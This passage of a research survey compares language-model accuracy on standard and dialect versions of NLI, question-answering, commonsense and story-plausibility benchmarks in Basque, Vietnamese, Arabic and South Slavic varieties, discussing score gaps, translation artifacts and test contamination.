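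Even a perfect check would eliminate only one alternative to dialect, leaving informality, ordinary rewording and label errors.

### Newer models and the larger dataset

The only newer models with published XNLIvar results appear to be nine Basque encoders that Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues (2025), in *BERnaT*, trained from scratch. They made three sizes of model and trained each size on standard Basque, on a mixture of social media and historical texts, or on both. They then fine-tuned all nine on the Basque translation of MultiNLI. The scores are averages of three runs, in percent, on the native set and the full Basque dialect set:

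| Training text | Medium | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Basque | 67.31 → 65.21 | 71.28 → 68.05 | 74.93 → 74.05 |
| Social media and historical | 61.89 → 58.50 | 66.72 → 65.14 | 64.52 → 63.68 |
| Both | 66.51 → 62.30 | 67.95 → 64.91 | 72.79 → 72.82 |

The three large models lost less than a point or nothing, while the smaller ones lost 1.6 to 4.2 points. The extra sentence versions in the full set may again make the gaps look smaller. The large model trained on both kinds of text has no gap, but the one trained only on standard Basque is more accurate on both sets, so a dialect speaker would get more correct answers from it.

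All three large models scored lower on Western than on Central, by 3.1, 3.0 and 5.9 points. This agrees with mDeBERTa's results, but it isn't independent evidence about the dialects, because all the models were tested on the same items. If the Western speakers happened to receive harder sentences, every model would tend to score lower on the Western items. For two of the three models, the lowest score was again on the 63 Navarrese items.

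There seem to be no published XNLIvar results for generative models newer than Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Both were more than two years old in December 2026, so their scores are not a good guide to what current models can do. Researchers could run current models on the files HiTZ has released, although some may have seen the items and labels during training. Bengoetxea's thesis plan from November 2025, *Language Variability in Basque*, lists testing more models on dialect NLI as future work.

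The plan also includes a July 2024 exchange with the chatbot Claude. Bengoetxea wrote "How are you?" in a Central dialect, and Claude replied in German that it couldn't understand the question. When asked whether it spoke Basque, it recognized the language and answered. XNLIvar is less likely to reveal this kind of failure, because each item has at least one full sentence of context and the hypothesis is apparently in standard Basque.

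No model results seem to have appeared for Parallel XNLIvar either. Bengoetxea and colleagues introduced it in 2026 without testing any models on it. The dataset is available on Hugging Face, where it has about 16,900 rows. That would fit three dialect versions of both the 5,010 translated test items and the 621 native ones, which come to 16,893 rows, while the translated items alone would need only 15,030.

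If the native items are included, researchers could compare three dialects on the same sentences, originally written in Basque. The translated items would give much more precise results, but even 5,010 pairs would be too few to confirm a 0.44-point difference between Western and Central if 10% of the answers change between the two dialects.

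## Inference and question answering in Vietnamese and Arabic dialects

In 2026, Tran and colleagues tested ten models on VialectBench, the Vietnamese benchmark. The models' average score was 2.82 points lower in dialect than in standard Vietnamese. The models date from 2023 to 2025. Nine are open models with at most nine billion parameters, and the tenth is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### Four tasks in six Vietnamese dialects

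The benchmark has 100 standard items for each of four tasks. The models answer multiple-choice questions about school reading texts, judge NLI pairs based on news articles, find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, and name the emotion in a social media post. The table shows the average gap for the ten models in percentage points. A negative number means the models did better in dialect.

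| Dialect group | Multiple choice | NLI | Question answering | Emotion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 0.30 | −1.50 | 0.21 | −0.70 | −0.42 |
| Thanh Hóa | 3.50 | 1.60 | 4.02 | −0.20 | 2.23 |
| Nghệ An and Hà Tĩnh | 3.30 | 1.40 | 8.31 | 5.90 | 4.73 |
| Quảng Bình to Huế | 4.30 | 4.20 | 9.76 | 6.40 | 6.17 |
| Đà Nẵng to Bình Thuận | 2.10 | 0.60 | 6.65 | 0.40 | 2.44 |
| Southern | 1.80 | 2.40 | 2.33 | 0.70 | 1.81 |
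| Average | 2.55 | 1.45 | 5.21 | 2.08 | 2.82 |

The losses are largest for dialects of the central coast, from Nghệ An to Huế. Nine of the ten models did worst on the dialects from Quảng Bình to Huế. The exception, GPT-4o, lost 1.9 points on those dialects and 2.0 on Southern Vietnamese. Emotion recognition got clearly worse only in the two hardest dialect groups.

Harmful flips made up an average of 6.54% of items in the four Central groups (all except Northern and Southern). For about one question in fifteen, the model would therefore give a speaker from central Vietnam a wrong answer but answer the same question correctly in the standard language. The average gap in these groups was 3.9 points, so helpful flips probably made up 2% to 3% of items. This estimate is rough because the question-answering scores include partial credit and the flip counts don't.

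### Is NLI really the most robust task?

NLI has the smallest average gap, but its scores also had the least room to fall, since the ten models averaged only 50.4% on the standard versions. The pairs come from an adversarial dataset, meaning that people wrote them to be hard for models.

Two models scored too low to show much of a gap between versions. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 33% on every version, and Vistral 7B, a model adapted to Vietnamese, scored between 17% and 21%, well below chance.

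The average NLI score was about 17 points above chance, and the models lost 8.5% of that margin in dialect. In question answering, where guessing scores close to zero, they averaged 70.4 in the standard language and lost 7.4% of that in dialect. By this measure, NLI was no more robust than question answering. Without Qwen2.5 0.5B and Vistral, the losses fall to 7.5% for NLI and 6.4% for question answering.

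The design also makes NLI easier, because only the hypothesis is in dialect and the model still reads the premise in standard Vietnamese. The gap might well be larger if the premise were in dialect too.

GPT-4o had the highest NLI score, but it also lost more points in dialect on NLI than on any other task. It scored 74% in the standard language, 76% in Northern, and between 69% and 72% in the other five groups, an average loss of 2.8 points. Its loss over all four tasks was only about one point, because its multiple-choice score hardly changed and its question-answering score was half a point higher in dialect. With 100 items, a loss of 2.8 points could be due to chance, but these results give no reason to think that NLI is unaffected by dialect.

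### Dialect questions about standard passages

Tran and colleagues suggest that, in question answering, models have trouble matching a dialect question to the evidence in a passage in the standard language. This is plausible because a regional question word can obscure what the speaker wants to know. In Central Vietnamese, for example, *mô* can mean "where" (*đâu* in standard Vietnamese). A model that doesn't recognize it may look for a date or a name instead of a place.

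But mixing dialect with standard text can't be the whole explanation, because NLI also pairs a dialect sentence with a standard text, and its gap is much smaller in points. The multiple-choice task has the same mixture, since the speakers rewrote the questions and answer options but not the reading texts. In that task, the answer options limit the effect of a misunderstanding. In question answering, the model has to pick the right words out of a whole passage, and its score can fall almost to zero.

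Two weak models account for about two-fifths of the average loss in question answering. Mistral 7B (2024) fell from 54.3 to 30.5 in the dialects of Nghệ An and Hà Tĩnh, and Qwen2.5 0.5B fell from 38.9 to 17.1 in the dialects from Quảng Bình to Huế. Gemma 2 9B (2024) lost only 2.3 points on average.

Rewriting the passages in dialect as well would test Tran and colleagues' explanation. Scores should partly recover if the mismatch between question and passage is the main problem, but fall further if the models don't know the dialect words.

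### Arabic NLI: machine-translated dialects

Arabic speakers use regional dialects in everyday conversation and Modern Standard Arabic mainly in writing and formal speech. Faisal, Ahia and colleagues (2024) published the best-known NLI scores for Arabic dialects in *DIALECTBENCH*, a collection of tests covering 281 language varieties. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa (2019) on English and tested it on nine varieties of Arabic.

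| Variety | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 73.83% | |
| Najdi (central Saudi Arabia) | 69.02% | 4.81 |
| Ta'izzi-Adeni (Yemen) | 68.72% | 5.11 |
| Egyptian | 65.87% | 7.96 |
| South Levantine | 64.13% | 9.70 |
| North Levantine | 61.74% | 12.09 |
| North Mesopotamian | 58.94% | 14.89 |
| Moroccan | 58.30% | 15.53 |
| Tunisian | 50.18% | 23.65 |

These gaps are far larger than those in Basque or Vietnamese, but no Arabic speaker wrote the test items. Faisal and colleagues found no existing NLI dataset for dialects, so they used Meta's machine translation model NLLB-200 to translate the 5,010 English XNLI test items into each variety and kept the original labels. They call the result a "translate-test" dataset, although the encoder reads the Arabic directly, not an English translation.

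A low score can therefore result from XLM-RoBERTa handling Moroccan Arabic poorly or from NLLB-200 translating into it poorly. Machine translation errors lowered XLM-RoBERTa large's score by 5.7 points even in standard Basque, and translation into Arabic dialects is probably worse. In *AraDiCE*, Mousi, Durrani and colleagues (2024) gave an NLLB model extra training on dialect data and had people compare three versions of it. The evaluators found none of the three translations acceptable for 35% to 60% of the Egyptian sentences and 11% to 21% of the Levantine ones, depending on the source.

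Some of the 15.5-point Moroccan gap probably reflects real difficulty with the dialect. If XLM-RoBERTa understood both varieties equally well, the translations would have had to change the correct label of about a quarter of the items to produce a gap that large, which seems high. But garbled translations can also make an item harder to interpret without changing its label, and these scores can't separate that effect from difficulty with the dialect.

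The ranking of the dialects also depends on the encoder. With mBERT, a multilingual model from 2018, Moroccan scored 54.65%, slightly above Egyptian at 54.53%. Tunisian came last with both encoders.

### Commonsense and reading comprehension in AraDiCE

For AraDiCE, Mousi and colleagues translated English tests into Modern Standard Arabic with Google Translate, and then into Egyptian and Levantine with their own systems. A team of 32 native speakers corrected about 45,000 translated items, with one person per item, and expert translators reviewed a random sample. As with other rewrites, the dialect versions may stay close to Modern Standard Arabic.

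The benchmark includes three commonsense tests. PIQA has 1,838 questions about how to do everyday physical tasks, each with two possible solutions. Winogrande has 1,267 items about what a pronoun or blank in a sentence refers to. OpenBookQA has 500 questions that combine elementary science with everyday knowledge.

Mousi and colleagues tested four models from 2023 or 2024 without giving them solved examples. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B are general multilingual models, while Jais 13B and AceGPT 13B were built for Arabic. Jais did best overall on the commonsense tests in both standard and dialectal Arabic. Llama 3 and Mistral did much worse in dialect than in English, and on Winogrande they also did worse in dialect than in standard Arabic.

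Only the comparison with standard Arabic isolates the effect of dialect. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, Llama 3 scored 85% in English, 74% in standard Arabic, 73% in Egyptian and 71% in Levantine. Its score fell 11 points from English to standard Arabic, but only one to three points further in the dialects.

Models built for Arabic also do worse on dialects. On Belebele, a set of 900 four-option questions about short passages, Jais had the highest score in standard Arabic, 57%, but scored 49% in both dialects. This 8-point drop is a quarter of its margin above chance. Belebele already had Arabic dialect versions, so this result doesn't depend on AraDiCE's translations.

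*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) tests knowledge of customs and social expectations in conversations. It likewise reports that models that reason correctly in standard Arabic often fail to do so in dialect.

### Exam questions in five Arabic dialects

For *DialectalArabicMMLU*, Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025) had teams of native or near-native speakers translate 3,135 English exam questions and their answer options into five dialects, without machine translation. The questions cover 32 subjects, from astronomy to marketing. Each team had a translator, a reviewer and an adjudicator. Native speakers rated a sample of the translations and found inaccuracies in about 5%. The Emirati and Syrian teams then revised their work.

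Nineteen open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 12B (2025), had the following average scores:

| Variety | Average accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 51.9% | |
| Emirati | 49.8% | 2.1 |
| Egyptian | 48.9% | 3.0 |
| Saudi | 48.2% | 3.7 |
| Syrian | 46.6% | 5.3 |
| Moroccan | 45.0% | 6.9 |

All 19 models scored lower in every dialect than in standard Arabic. Because the result is so consistent and each variety had more than 3,000 questions, this is the strongest evidence of a dialect gap in Arabic. Altakrori and colleagues later added Jais-2 70B (2025), a much larger model, which scored 70.7% in standard Arabic and averaged 67.2% in dialect. Its 3.5-point gap is close to the other models' average of 4.2 points, but it lost only about 8% of its margin above chance, compared with 16% for the others.

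Some of the gap may come from differences between translators. Elsafty, Deußer and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Jev on Arabic* that 2,384 distinct questions also appear in MMMLU, an earlier Arabic translation of the same exams. This suggests that most of the standard versions come from MMMLU and that different people, with different instructions, wrote the dialect versions. The dialect translators had to use simple, conversational language, which could make some questions easier and others less precise. Models may also have seen the MMMLU wording during training.

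Telling the models which dialect a question was in lowered average accuracy by about two points in each dialect. Translating the dialect questions into English with Google Translate raised accuracy by 5.6 points, but translating the standard Arabic questions raised it by 5.3. The gap between dialect and standard Arabic therefore stayed at about four points, and the gain mostly reflects how much better some of these models are in English.

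Newer models still do worse on dialect. Elsafty and colleagues tested Jev 1.14.0 (2026), which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, on four datasets with matched standard and dialect items. Its average loss on the dialect items ranged from 0.35 points on topic classification, which could be due to chance, to 7.94 points.

They also compared Jev's gaps with those of Gemma 4 31B (2026) and Jais-2 8B. Jev's gap was larger than either model's on banking questions in Palestinian Arabic, but the other comparisons with these two models were inconclusive. A model's gap on one dataset evidently does not reliably predict its gap on another.

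Low accuracy may hide some dialect effects in Arabic, as it does in Vietnamese NLI. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) reports only small losses from features of a less prestigious Arabic dialect on several exam benchmarks. But most models did poorly on these benchmarks (the top score was about 66%), and many of their errors may have been unrelated to dialect.

### Comparing the languages

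In both Vietnamese and Arabic, the average loss varies several-fold between dialects. Distance from the standard language seems to be part of the reason. Of the five dialects in DialectalArabicMMLU, Moroccan shares the fewest words with standard Arabic and has the largest gap. Saudi, however, shares the most words and still has a larger gap than Emirati or Egyptian.

The sizes of the gaps are much harder to compare across languages, because the datasets differ in almost every respect.

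| Dataset | Who wrote the dialect text | Which parts are in dialect | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VialectBench, NLI | Speakers, from standard Vietnamese | Hypothesis | 1.45 (ten models) |
| DIALECTBENCH, Arabic NLI | NLLB-200, from English | Premise and hypothesis | 11.7 (XLM-RoBERTa) |
| DialectalArabicMMLU | Speakers, from English | Question and answer options | 4.2 (19 models) |

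Drops in score are hard to compare across dialects even when the encoder is the same. With English training data, XLM-RoBERTa lost 3.85 points in Basque dialect and 15.53 in Moroccan Arabic. This fourfold difference may partly reflect how the test sets were made, since speakers wrote the Basque dialect text, apparently for the premises only, while a machine translated both the premises and the hypotheses into Moroccan Arabic.

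A fair comparison would need speakers to rewrite the same items in each language. Basque speakers did this for Parallel XNLIvar, and XNLI contains the same 5,010 test items in standard Arabic and Vietnamese.

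## Choosing causes and effects in South Slavic dialects

In early 2024, GPT-4, then one of the best models, chose the more plausible cause or effect in 96% of the COPA questions in standard Slovenian, but in only 59.5% of the same questions in the Cerkno dialect. Random guessing would get 50%. The drop of 36.5 points is about three times as large as Llama 3.1 70B's drop in Basque dialect.

### GPT-4 and Mixtral in three dialects

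Ljubešić and colleagues tested two generative models, the January 2024 version of GPT-4 and the open model Mixtral 8x7B (2023), on DIALECT-COPA. The instructions were in English and described the task only as "in another language", without naming the dialect. The researchers tested the models on the 400 public training questions so that others could repeat the experiment. They ran each model once without examples and once with ten solved questions in the same variety. Each cell shows the standard score followed by the dialect score, in percent.

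| Standard → dialect | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, ten examples | Mixtral, no examples | Mixtral, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenian → Cerkno | 96.0 → 59.5 | 98.0 → 73.8 | 68.3 → 40.5 | 80.3 → 50.0 |
| Croatian → Chakavian | 96.3 → 77.8 | 98.8 → 87.0 | 70.5 → 58.0 | 81.8 → 60.3 |
| Serbian → Torlak | 96.8 → 92.5 | 99.0 → 96.8 | 71.3 → 63.8 | 79.5 → 74.8 |

GPT-4 also scored 98.8% in English without examples, so it had the everyday knowledge that the questions require. In Cerkno it kept only about 20% of its margin above chance, compared with 60% in Chakavian and 91% in Torlak. Torlak, the closest of the three to its standard, was barely harder for GPT-4 than standard Macedonian, where it scored 94.5%.

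The Torlak loss is small but unlikely to be luck. Without examples, GPT-4 missed 13 of the 400 questions in Serbian and 30 in Torlak, a difference of 17. At most 13 answers could therefore have changed from wrong to right, and at most 30 from right to wrong. Even with both at their maximum, McNemar's statistic would be 17²/43, or 6.7, well above the 3.84 needed for the 5% level. A gap is easier to interpret when the standard score is nearly perfect, because few answers can change from wrong to right.

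Mixtral's 40.5% in Cerkno is worse than guessing, probably because it often gave an answer that was neither "1" nor "2". With ten examples it scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing. Neither score is a sign that it understood any Cerkno, so the gaps between its standard Slovenian and Cerkno scores mostly reflect how well it did in standard Slovenian.

In *JSI and WüNLP at the DIALECT-COPA Shared Task*, Ljubešić, Kuzman and colleagues (2024) tested eight more generative models without giving them examples. None clearly beat guessing in the Cerkno dialect. GPT-3.5 Turbo came closest with 54.7%, although it scored 80.2% in standard Slovenian. It did much better in the Torlak dialect, scoring 74.5%, compared with 83.0% in Serbian.

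### Do examples teach the task or the dialect?

Ten solved examples raised GPT-4's score by 14 points in Cerkno, 9 in Chakavian and 4 in Torlak. They might help by clarifying the task or showing the model what the dialect looks like.

One Chakavian question shows why the dialect itself could be the obstacle. A girl finds a bug in her cereal, and the model must choose whether she then pours milk into the bowl or loses her appetite. The Croatian version uses *kukca* for the bug, but the Chakavian translator wrote *neko blago*, and in standard Croatian *blago* usually means "treasure". A model that processes the sentence as standard Croatian has little basis for choosing the lost appetite, even if it can do the task well.

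To separate the two effects, Ljubešić and colleagues removed parts of the ten examples. One prompt kept only the sentences, as samples of the language. Another kept the questions and both options but left out the answers. These are Mixtral's scores, in percent, on the 400 training questions:

| What the prompt contained | Cerkno | Torlak | Average of four standard languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 40.5 | 63.7 | 69.1 |
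| Sentences only | 51.5 | 69.8 | 74.5 |
| Unsolved questions | 49.2 | 74.5 | 78.6 |
| Solved questions | 50.0 | 74.8 | 78.0 |

The answers made little difference. Solved questions added 10.3 points on average in the two dialects, and sentences without answers added 8.6. The researchers conclude that the examples mainly teach the dialect.

Mixtral's results only weakly support that conclusion. Nearly two-thirds of the gain from sentences alone came from Cerkno, where the score only rose from below chance to chance. The longer prompt may just have made Mixtral more likely to answer "1" or "2". In Torlak, sentences alone gave a little over half of the total gain. They also added 5.4 points in the standard languages, in which Mixtral was presumably much more proficient. The prompts with examples also worded the task differently from the prompt without them, so part of the improvement could come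 from the new wording.

GPT-4's results are better evidence, because it scored well above chance even without examples. On the 500 test questions, its average over the three dialects was 75% without examples, 83% with the sentences from ten questions, and 87% with ten questions without their answers. The sentences helped more in Cerkno than in Torlak, as expected if GPT-4 was learning the dialect from them. It also had little left to learn about the task, since it scored 96% in the standard languages. A useful control would be to add sentences from ten questions in standard Slovenian to the Cerkno prompt. If those helped much less, the gain would have to come from the dialect.

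Whatever the explanation, about thirty sentences of dialect, which need no labels, recovered a good part of the performance GPT-4 had lost. In preliminary tests, increasing the number of examples from ten to twenty added almost nothing.

### The 2024 shared task

These experiments were part of a competition at VarDial, a workshop on closely related languages and dialects. Teams received training questions in Cerkno, Torlak and the standard languages. The organizers kept Chakavian back as a surprise, to find out how systems would cope with a dialect for which they had no training data. Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Data-Augmentation-Based Dialectal Adaptation for LLM*, list the best entries, with accuracy in percent on the 500 test questions:

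| Team | Model | Method | Cerkno | Chakavian | Torlak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSI | GPT-4 | Ten unsolved dialect questions in the prompt | 73.4 | 89.0 | 97.4 |
| UNIRI | GPT-4 | Dialect dictionaries and reasoning instructions | 70.8 | 76.4 | |
| UNIRI | GPT-4 | Repeated prompting without examples | 66.4 | 77.4 | 89.4 |
| GMU | Aya-101 | Four solved questions in the prompt | 69.4 | 75.6 | 84.0 |
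| WüNLP | Mixtral | Fine-tuning on the standard language | 55.6 | 60.6 | 73.8 |
| CLaC | XLM-RoBERTa base | Fine-tuning | 56.4 | 52.2 | 57.0 |

The table ranks systems by their dialect scores. It doesn't include their standard-language scores on the same questions, so it doesn't show the gap between the two.

In Chakavian, prompts with ten unsolved questions scored 12.6 points higher than prompts with a dictionary. A dictionary explains single words, while whole sentences also show endings, word order and the translator's spelling. But the two teams' prompts also differed in other ways.

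XLM-RoBERTa base scored barely above chance, although its larger version did best on Basque NLI. COPA has 400 training questions per variety, far fewer than NLI. When Faisal and Anastasopoulos fine-tuned the base model on English and on Croatian, it reached only 54% in each, so its dialect scores are low mostly because it failed to learn the task.

#### Prompting against fine-tuning

The JSI team, from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, prompted models without fine-tuning them. The WüNLP team, led from the University of Würzburg, fine-tuned Mixtral on 400 solved questions, either in English or in the standard language closest to the dialect. To save computing power, the team trained only a small set of added weights.

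On 100 validation questions per dialect, training on the standard language gave an average of 67.5% in Cerkno and Torlak, compared with 61.5% for training on English. On the larger test sets, the averages were almost the same. Ljubešić and colleagues also found that fine-tuning Mixtral on 400 solved questions in another variety brought it to roughly the level it reached with ten unsolved dialect questions in its prompt. Both results were modest, since Mixtral stayed close to chance in Cerkno either way.

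The choice of prompt could matter more than either method. The JSI team reports that Aya-101, an open model trained on instructions in 101 languages, scored 53.0% on the Cerkno dialect without examples, and that adding examples made its results worse. The GMU team, from George Mason University, got 69.4% from the same model. Their prompt had a differently worded instruction and four examples instead of ten, all of the same type as the question (four causes for a cause question). The two scores come from different sets of questions, but that alone can't explain a 16-point difference, so a low dialect score from one prompt is weak evidence about what a model can do.

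#### Creating more training data

Four hundred questions per language is very little, so Faisal and Anastasopoulos produced more in several ways. They swapped premises and correct answers, so a question about the effect of "I poured water on my sleeping friend", with the answer "My friend awoke", also yielded a question about why the friend awoke. They machine-translated GPT-4's English questions into the four standard languages, and converted Macedonian from Cyrillic to Latin script.

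For Chakavian they had Claude 3 (2024) translate the Croatian training questions, using grammar rules from an online language forum and some translated song lyrics. The result was quite different from the speaker's version:

| Version | The girl found a bug in her cereal. She lost her appetite. |
|---|---|
| Croatian | *Djevojka je pronašla kukca u žitaricama. Izgubila je apetit.* |
| Chakavian speaker | *Mlada je našla neko blago va žitaricah. Je zgubila tiek.* |
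| Claude 3 | *Divojka je našla buba u žitarican. Zgubila je tiek.* |

Some of the mismatch may come from the forum's rules, which probably describe the Chakavian of an area other than Žminj. One rule turns a final *-m* into *-n*, and Claude's *žitarican* has such an ending where the speaker from Žminj wrote *žitaricah*.

On the validation questions, fine-tuning Aya-101 on the enlarged data raised its average over seven varieties from 75% to 81%, and its Cerkno score from 62% to 70%. The gain disappeared on the test set. Aya-101 given four examples and no fine-tuning averaged 76.3%, while the five fine-tuned versions averaged between 74.7% and 76.1%. The best fine-tuned score in each dialect was at most 0.8 points (four questions out of 500) above the untuned score. The version with extra Slovenian and Cerkno data did slightly worse in Cerkno than the untuned model.

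Faisal and Anastasopoulos nevertheless write in their abstract that augmentation led to substantial gains on all three test sets, but their figures don't support this for Aya-101. They also fine-tuned BERTić, a small encoder trained on Croatian, Serbian and closely related standard languages. Its validation average rose from 61% to 65% with more data. Its best test average was 64.0%, but there is no test score for a version trained only on the original questions, so the new data's contribution is unknown.

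### A colloquial variety with no gap

Non-standard varieties do not always lower a model's accuracy. COPAL-ID, a 2023 dataset by Wibowo and colleagues, contains new COPA-style questions about everyday life in Indonesia, in both standard Indonesian and the colloquial Indonesian of Jakarta. Ljubešić and colleagues cite its results, in which GPT-4, given five examples, answered 89.09% of the questions correctly in standard Indonesian and 89.62% in the Jakartan variety.

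The most likely reason is that millions of people use Jakartan Indonesian in daily life, including in writing online, so GPT-4's training data probably included a lot of it. People rarely write in the Cerkno dialect. If this explanation is right, a variety is hard for a model because it is rare in writing, and being non-standard matters little in itself.

Other differences between the datasets could contribute. The Indonesian questions depend on local culture, and GPT-4 may have missed the same 10% or so in both versions because it lacked that knowledge. The prompt also contained five examples, which would have narrowed any gap, though examples didn't come close to closing the gap in Cerkno or Chakavian.

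### Newer models on Global PIQA

GPT-4's scores are nearly three years old. *Global PIQA* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2025), a test of everyday reasoning in 141 language varieties, provides newer scores for the same dialects. The researchers revised it in 2026 and tested 146 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (all 2026).

The test has two parts. For the *non-parallel* part, speakers wrote 100 questions directly in each variety, often about local food or customs, with two options each. The *parallel* part has 103 questions with four options each. These questions are the same in all 131 varieties, so only this part can isolate an effect of dialect. Two English speakers wrote them, trying to avoid cultural references. Gemini models then translated them, and at least one native speaker corrected or approved each translation.

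The main results table gives the best accuracy that *any* tested model reached in each variety, in percent:

| Variety | Parallel | Non-parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Slovenian | 100 | 100 |
| Cerkno | 93 | 98 |
| Standard Croatian | 99 | 100 |
| Chakavian | 91 | 86 |
| Standard Serbian (Latin script) | 100 | 100 |
| Torlak (Latin script) | 100 | 95 |
| Standard Slovak | 100 | 100 |
| Šariš (Slovak dialect) | 98 | 97 |
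| Modern Standard Arabic | 99 | 96 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 99 | 95 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 97 | 90 |
| Yemeni Arabic | 93 | 95 |

Two rows may therefore describe different models, so the difference between them can't be taken as any one model's dialect gap. However, every tested model missed at least seven of the 103 parallel questions in Cerkno and at least nine in Chakavian, while at least one model answered every question correctly in standard Slovenian. These two dialects, the hardest for GPT-4, still cause errors, but far fewer. The best Cerkno score is about 91% of the way from chance to perfect, compared with 19% for GPT-4 on COPA without examples and 48% with ten. The questions are different, so these figures are only a rough measure of progress.

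The best models make almost no errors in Torlak and Šariš. (Šariš also has its own COPA-style dataset, ŠarišCOPA.) The same is true of most Arabic dialects. The best parallel scores for the twelve in the test average just under 98%, and three of the four Levantine varieties reach 100%. The table lists only the best scores, so it provides little evidence about the smaller models that showed clear gaps on Arabic exam questions. Chang and colleagues have published every model's score in every variety, so anyone can calculate the gaps for each model.

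The translation method may also make the dialects look easier than they are, because a speaker correcting a machine's draft tends to leave acceptable phrases alone. The Gemini models were then tested on questions whose wording came partly from Gemini.

The averages in *Global PIQA* can also hide how well models handle dialects. The benchmark groups varieties by how much data exists for them, but it labels Cerkno "medium-resource" because Slovenian is, and Torlak "high-resource" because Serbian is. Chakavian has its own language code and falls into the lowest group. A good average for high-resource languages is therefore weak evidence of how well models handle their dialects.

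### Public questions and secret tests

The English COPA questions and their answers have been public since 2011, and the translations into standard Slovenian, Croatian, Serbian and Macedonian are also public. A model may have memorized the answers during training, a problem known as *contamination*.

Contamination could distort a dialect comparison in two ways. If a model has memorized the standard version but doesn't recognize the dialect version, its standard score will be inflated and the gap will be too large. If it recognizes a famous English question through the dialect, it can recall the answer without understanding the rest of the sentence, which makes the dialect score too high. In the published examples, the two options also stay in the same order in every language, so having memorized only the answer label "1" would help. Nobody has measured how much either effect contributes to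 GPT-4's scores.

Sharing the dialect test questions only on request keeps their wording out of training data, but their content is still public in English. The other 500 questions in each dialect are public, including the 400 used for the GPT-4 and Mixtral scores, so a newer model may have trained on the same items a researcher would use to compare it with GPT-4. It could also have learned the translator's spelling from them and so do better on the test questions. That would be real learning, but of one person's way of writing Cerkno, so it might help other speakers less.

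The test questions are also hard to keep secret during testing. GPT-4 runs on OpenAI's computers, so the JSI and UNIRI teams had to send the company the questions to get their scores. The provider's terms determine whether such questions can end up in a later model's training data.

Writing new questions avoids the problem for a while. COPAL-ID uses newly written questions, as does the parallel part of Global PIQA, although that part borrows ideas from older English tests. Global PIQA is freely available online under terms that forbid training on it, but these protect it only as long as developers notice and follow them.

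## Judging everyday stories in Western Basque

A model can choose the right option in a COPA question for the wrong reason, and you can't tell this from its score. BasPhyCo, which Bengoetxea and colleagues published in February 2026, also tests the reason. It has 356 five-sentence stories in standard and Western Basque, 117 plausible and 239 implausible. A model has to decide whether each story could happen, find the conflicting sentences, and identify what is physically wrong.

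The stories come from GITA, an Italian dataset written by a professional linguist. They describe concrete actions, such as opening a door, and leave out mental ones, such as thinking or liking. The sentences are all grammatically simple, so that mistakes are more likely to come from faulty physical reasoning.

The linguist made plausible stories implausible in two ways. In the 117 *cloze* stories, a new sentence replaces one of the original five. In the 122 *order* stories, two sentences trade places. Each sentence makes sense by itself, so a model has to consider the story as a whole.

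### Three questions about each story

In the cloze version of the story about George's glass of water, the water gets cold after George turns on the microwave.

| Level | Question | Correct answer | Name of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the story plausible? | No | Accuracy |
| 2 | Which sentences conflict? | The third (he turns on the microwave) and the fourth (the water gets cold) | Consistency |
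| 3 | Which physical state is involved? | Temperature | Verifiability |

At the third level, the model chooses from 14 states, including wet, open, edible, conscious and in pieces. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025), which tested models on GITA, gives an example for "power". Marta turns on the gas, puts a pot on the stove, pours in some broth, turns off the gas, then cooks the broth for an hour. The story is impossible only because of the order of events, not because of any single word.

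Each level counts only the stories the model solved at the previous level. If the model calls George's story plausible, it fails at all three levels, even if it could have picked out the right sentences. Plausible stories contain no conflict, so the second and third scores are percentages of the 239 implausible ones. For example, a verifiability score of 26.78% means the model answered all three questions correctly for 64 stories.

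Some of the stored answers may be wrong. In the annotated example from Bengoetxea and colleagues, Mikel opens the fridge, takes the milk, gets a bowl and a spoon, and puts the spoon in the bowl. The annotation marks this story as implausible, with a conflict between the first two sentences, but nothing in it is impossible. Mikel probably *closed* the fridge in the intended version. An error like this would affect both the standard and Western scores, so it matters more for the scores than for the gap between them.

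### Scores at the three levels

Bengoetxea and colleagues tested eight generative models, with three solved examples in the prompt. The table leaves out two models built for Italian, which did very poorly in Basque. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 are from 2024, and Latxa 3.1 is from 2025. Each cell shows the standard score followed by the Western score, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Verifiability |
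|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.83 → 74.16 | 47.70 → 35.56 | 26.78 → 17.57 |
| Latxa 3.1 70B | 81.46 → 80.34 | 48.12 → 46.86 | 30.54 → 28.03 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.36 → 57.87 | 24.27 → 18.41 | 8.37 → 6.69 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.01 → 64.61 | 25.10 → 21.34 | 7.53 → 5.44 |
| Latxa 3.1 8B | 65.45 → 63.48 | 23.43 → 17.99 | 8.79 → 9.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.30 → 51.12 | 11.30 → 9.62 | 5.02 → 4.18 |

At the first level, Llama 3.1 70B classified 38 fewer stories correctly in Western Basque than in standard Basque. It got 54 stories wrong in the standard version and 92 in the Western one, so at most 146 answers changed between right and wrong. McNemar's statistic is therefore at least 38²/146, or 9.9, which is significant at the 1% level. The test assumes that the stories are independent, but the versions of a story share most of their sentences, so the evidence is a little weaker. Latxa 3.1 70B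 classified only four fewer stories correctly in Western Basque, which is too small a difference to be significant however many answers changed.

Judging a story can depend on a dialect word. In one story, Jon has a big garden, Elur (apparently a pet) is in it, Jon opens the gate, Elur leaves, and the garden is empty. The standard version uses *alde egin du* for "left", and the Western version uses *ospa egin dau*. A model that hasn't learned *ospa egin* has no good basis for judging whether the garden should be empty.

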